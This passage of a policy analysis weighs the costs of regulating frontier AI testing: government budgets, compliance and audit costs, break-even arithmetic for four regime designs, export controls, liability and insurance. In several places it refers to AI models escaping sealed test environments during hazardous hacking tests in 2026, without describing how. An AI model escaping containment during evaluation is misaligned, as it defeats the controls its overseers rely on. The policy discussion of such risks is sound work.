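The government's share of the cost of an AI testing regime is the easiest to estimate. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a federal loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a basic version of the work the White House has given it and $84 million a year to do all of it. Both estimates assume that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's own budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Britain's institute, UK AISI, gets £66 million a year.

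Those budgets pay for testing models, not for inspecting companies. The select agent programme had 62 inspector posts in 2017, and the same number would cost about $22 million a year at IFP's figure for staff cost. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that private-sector pay already makes testing experts hard to recruit.

### Costs to companies, researchers and the public

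Most estimates of what companies would pay come from people with a stake in the answer. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making developers report on their advanced models every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, or about two months of one person's work at each, as quoted in CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). CCIA, a technology trade association, called quarterly reports too burdensome and wanted them once or twice a year.

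The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter rules, put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for AEI, a conservative think tank, warned of billions of dollars in costs, but across the whole economy and partly because of California's privacy rules. Rinehart also reported that chatbots predicted much higher costs than officials had. These predictions are weak evidence because the chatbots had no accounts from companies that had complied.

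The price of an audit is even less certain, because Illinois's mandatory audits do not begin until 2028. For comparison, the three outsiders who reviewed the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI to study that one incident.

Some of the paperwork should get cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to take over tasks such as running standard evaluations, watching for incidents and filing reports. They suggest that a law could be written to take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work it requires. That delay would suit rules on routine reports, but it would be hard to justify for a rule about sealing test environments, since the danger already exists. AI also can't shorten the wait for an official's decision.

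Waiting for approval or being suspended could easily cost a large developer more than paperwork. Each day of delay would postpone about $14 million in sales for a product that earns $5 billion a year. Quality rules can also make ordinary materials expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that such rules account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel in nuclear power plants.

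Testing is already expensive, so small evaluators and academics can less easily afford extra costs. One public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks once, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times to check that the results were reliable would have cost about $320,000. One run of PaperBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, costs about $9,500.

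A narrow register would leave out most tests of this kind. But a small firm that runs hacking tests would have to contain them properly, which could cost far more than filling in a form. Even UK AISI, with over 100 technical staff, needed to improve the security of its test environment in October 2026. Open-source projects might also struggle. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) points out that they do not fit traditional ideas of ownership, so it may be unclear who has to file.

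The public would lose out if useful models or safety findings arrived late. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and cut the value users got from apps by about a third. A regime for a few dozen test sites would not affect thousands of small app makers, but the example shows that compliance budgets may leave out the public's losses. Late findings could also be dangerous. If a hacking test that would have exposed a flaw in common software waits a month for approval, criminals have another month to find the flaw first.

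### Would companies test less?

A badly designed regime could make AI more dangerous. If the law regulated hazardous tests but let companies release models without them, the cheapest way to comply would be to skip the tests. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena expect that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law does not say what an assessment must include, the company will have an incentive to do fewer or weaker assessments.

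A company could also keep testing but stop its agents early, which would let it truthfully say it had tested the model without ever seeing a dangerous ability. UK AISI has found that hacking tests with modest limits on computing power understate what models can do. Long attempts at Irregular's challenges cost from under $1 to nearly $100 each, and UK AISI says a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeats. The amount of text a model must process also rises steeply with the length of the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts it at thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

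This objection is weak against a short form that a company can file on the day it starts testing, but much stronger against a permit that takes weeks, because developers are often racing to release a model.

One remedy is to forbid release until the company has done a minimum set of tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this works for medicines because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected, so the company tests more to win approval. The company also has a reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product. For AI, the rule would have to specify how much computing power each test gets, or companies could meet it with tests that use too little to find much. Even then, companies might do the minimum and stop. The rule would also not cover models that a company never releases, such as OpenAI's research model, unless it applied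 to internal use. It would also require more of the hazardous tests that caused the trouble in 2026.

Exempting low-risk work, such as asking a model fixed questions, would spare most academics from these rules. But a company might test a model with its safeguards on just to qualify for the exemption, and so learn less about it. Officials could catch false descriptions by auditing a sample of exempt tests, but audits wouldn't stop a company from running a weak test and describing it accurately.

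Protecting prompt reports would make it less risky for a company to find a problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Officials could see trends, but they couldn't ask an anonymous company whether it had closed an open connection. It seems better not to fine companies for problems they report under their own names, while keeping the power to order repairs. Outside testers need protection too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose shielding them from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow agreed rules. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

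### Foreign experts and staff screening

Export controls already put companies under pressure to test less. American law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people work in the same office. The rules cover some unpublished information about making pathogens and toxins. A model may produce such information when biosecurity experts test it, and many of those experts are Canadian, British or EU citizens.

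*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that permission to share controlled information with foreign testers can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can wait, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. The Commerce Department waives the licence requirement for many transfers to nationals of 43 countries that cooperate on chemical and biological weapons controls. The State Department, which controls information about militarised agents, requires permission for nearly all foreign nationals.

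In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Bloomfield and colleagues don't report how many tests companies cancelled, so the amount of testing the controls prevent is unknown. They note that the controls can also encourage testing, because a company might be responsible if its released model gave controlled information to foreigners.

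They propose an exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits. Staff screening could not have prevented escapes in 2026, but the exemption would give it a clearer purpose in an AI regime. Waiting for clearance could be expensive. If 1,000 employees who each cost $350,000 a year were idle for a month, the wait would cost about $29 million, though in practice most would have other work to do.

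A reasonable compromise would be to screen only people who can copy a model's weights, switch off its safeguards or see the most sensitive biological results. The export agencies could then accept the same check instead of requiring a separate licence for each foreign expert. Officials would still have to decide which nationalities qualify, and a strict rule could exclude some of the best testers.

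### How bad would a disaster have to be?

Suppose a regime costs $200 million a year in total and prevents a tenth of the disasters of a certain kind. It pays for itself if

*n* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

where *n* is the number of disasters expected each year without the regime, *C* is its yearly cost, *r* is the share it prevents and *L* is the loss from each disaster. If each disaster costs $1 billion, the regime breaks even only if people expect two a year. If each costs $100 billion, a yearly chance of 2 per cent is enough.

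All the figures here are invented, so it helps to vary them. This table shows how often a disaster would have to happen for the regime to break even:

| Loss per disaster | $200 million a year, prevents 1 in 100 | $200 million a year, prevents 1 in 10 | $200 million a year, prevents half | $20 million a year, prevents 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 a year | 2 a year | Every 2.5 years | Every 5 years |
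| $10 billion | 2 a year | Every 5 years | Every 25 years | Every 50 years |
| $100 billion | Every 5 years | Every 50 years | Every 250 years | Every 500 years |

The most important assumption is the probability of a very large disaster. The estimate of the regime's cost might be wrong by a factor of ten, but estimates of the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster can easily differ by more than that, and there is no record of such disasters to check them against. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 5 per cent should support the regime in the original example, while someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

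The share of disasters that regulation would prevent is also a guess, since it has not been measured even for pathogens in more than 20 years of the select agent programme. It could even be negative if regulation led companies to test less. Suppose disasters caused by released models are ten times as likely as those caused by escapes during testing, and equally harmful. A regime that prevented a tenth of the escapes would do more harm than good if weaker testing made disasters after release more than 1 per cent more likely.

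Cheap rules can pay for themselves even if they prevent no catastrophe. Suppose an incident like those of 2026 costs $10 million, and a compulsory check for open connections costs $5 million a year and prevents half of such incidents. The check would break even if there would otherwise be one incident a year. The $200 million regime, if it prevented a tenth of such incidents, would break even only if there would otherwise be 200 a year.

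### Four designs compared

The costs below are rough illustrations. They use IFP's $350,000 per employee for companies as well as the government, and assume that 20 organisations run hazardous tests:

- **Incident reporting alone** needs ten officials, plus the 5,000 company hours in the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate.
- **Reporting plus registration** adds 20 officials and two employees at each organisation.
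- **Private audits** are an alternative to registration. Ten large developers each pay $3 million for an audit and spend as much again on staff time, on top of reporting.
- **Full licensing with government inspection** needs 150 officials and ten employees at each organisation, and delays one product that earns $5 billion a year by just under six days.

The third column assumes expected losses of $1 billion a year without any regime.

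| Design | Yearly cost | Share of losses it must prevent to break even | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting alone | $5 million | 0.5% | Officials can warn others about a fault | It covers only what companies notice |
| Reporting plus registration | $25 million | 2.5% | Officials know who is running hazardous tests, and with which contractors | Companies can leave tests out |
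| Private audits | $65 million | 6.5% | Experts check whether companies keep their promises | Companies pay their own auditors |
| Full licensing and inspection | $200 million | 20% | Officials can stop a test before it does harm | Delay, and less testing |

Reporting seems worth the cost under almost any assumptions. Registration probably is too, because officials who received one report about a faulty contractor could contact all its clients that day. Anthropic had to search its own records to discover its problem with Irregular.

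If expected losses are $1 billion a year, licensing would have to prevent another 17.5 per cent of them to justify costing $175 million more than registration. That seems a lot to ask, but the required share falls to 1.75 per cent if expected losses are $10 billion. If licensing held up the same product for a month, the yearly cost would rise to about $540 million. A cheaper version would let companies start most tests as soon as they had registered, and require approval only to restart after an escape. Twenty inspectors for this would add about $7 million to the cost of registration.

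The value of private audits depends on how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels. Because an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues also want automatic monitoring between audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objects that the necessary standards and auditors do not yet exist, although companies face penalties of up to $3 million. This objection is a good reason to start with simple checks, such as whether a test environment is sealed, while the auditing profession develops.

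### Lawsuits and insurance

The law could make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of setting rules for testing. A developer would then choose whichever precautions worked best, and officials would not have to keep a checklist up to date. Liability suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim knows what happened and the developer can afford the damages.

Legal liability works less well when victims do not notice an attack or cannot tell whose model was responsible, as happened in 2026. It also fails for the largest disasters. A company with $20 billion could pay only a fifth of a $100 billion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it account for the full danger. Victims would also need the test records, which the developer controls, so even liability would require rules about keeping logs.

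Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, and insurers could inspect test environments and charge careless companies more. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, while others sell special policies for it. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the uncertain risks of developing it. An insurer can't sensibly price coverage for an escape without knowing how often escapes happen, so incident reporting would have to come first.

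Some proposals would shield developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Companies would pay for the audits and have less reason to be careful.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

Fixed costs favour large companies. A $3 million audit would take 0.6 per cent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.06 per cent at one with $5 billion. A size threshold would spare smaller companies this cost, though a company just below it could still run a dangerous test. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law while several technology trade groups opposed it. The two companies might have endorsed it because they want safer AI, because they can afford audits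 more easily than their rivals, or both.

Critics of regulation also fear that companies will concentrate on passing audits instead of preventing harm, as AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* argues. NetChoice says that every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on improving AI or making it safer. That complaint is fair when the money goes to forms that nobody reads, but some compliance work, such as checking whether a test environment is sealed, is itself safety work.

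Others think the current plans give the companies too much influence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to a government review that is designed with the companies it covers, and to one that has no consequences for them. She wants universities and non-profit institutes to test models before and after release and publish the results. Governments and philanthropists would provide computing power and stable funding. Brundage and colleagues would rely on private auditors but put a separate body in charge of them. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

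Independent testing would make it harder for companies to hide bad results, and public funding would remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. But independent testing would also increase the number of places running hazardous tests. The testing institutes would have to register and contain their tests like everyone else, which would add to the cost.
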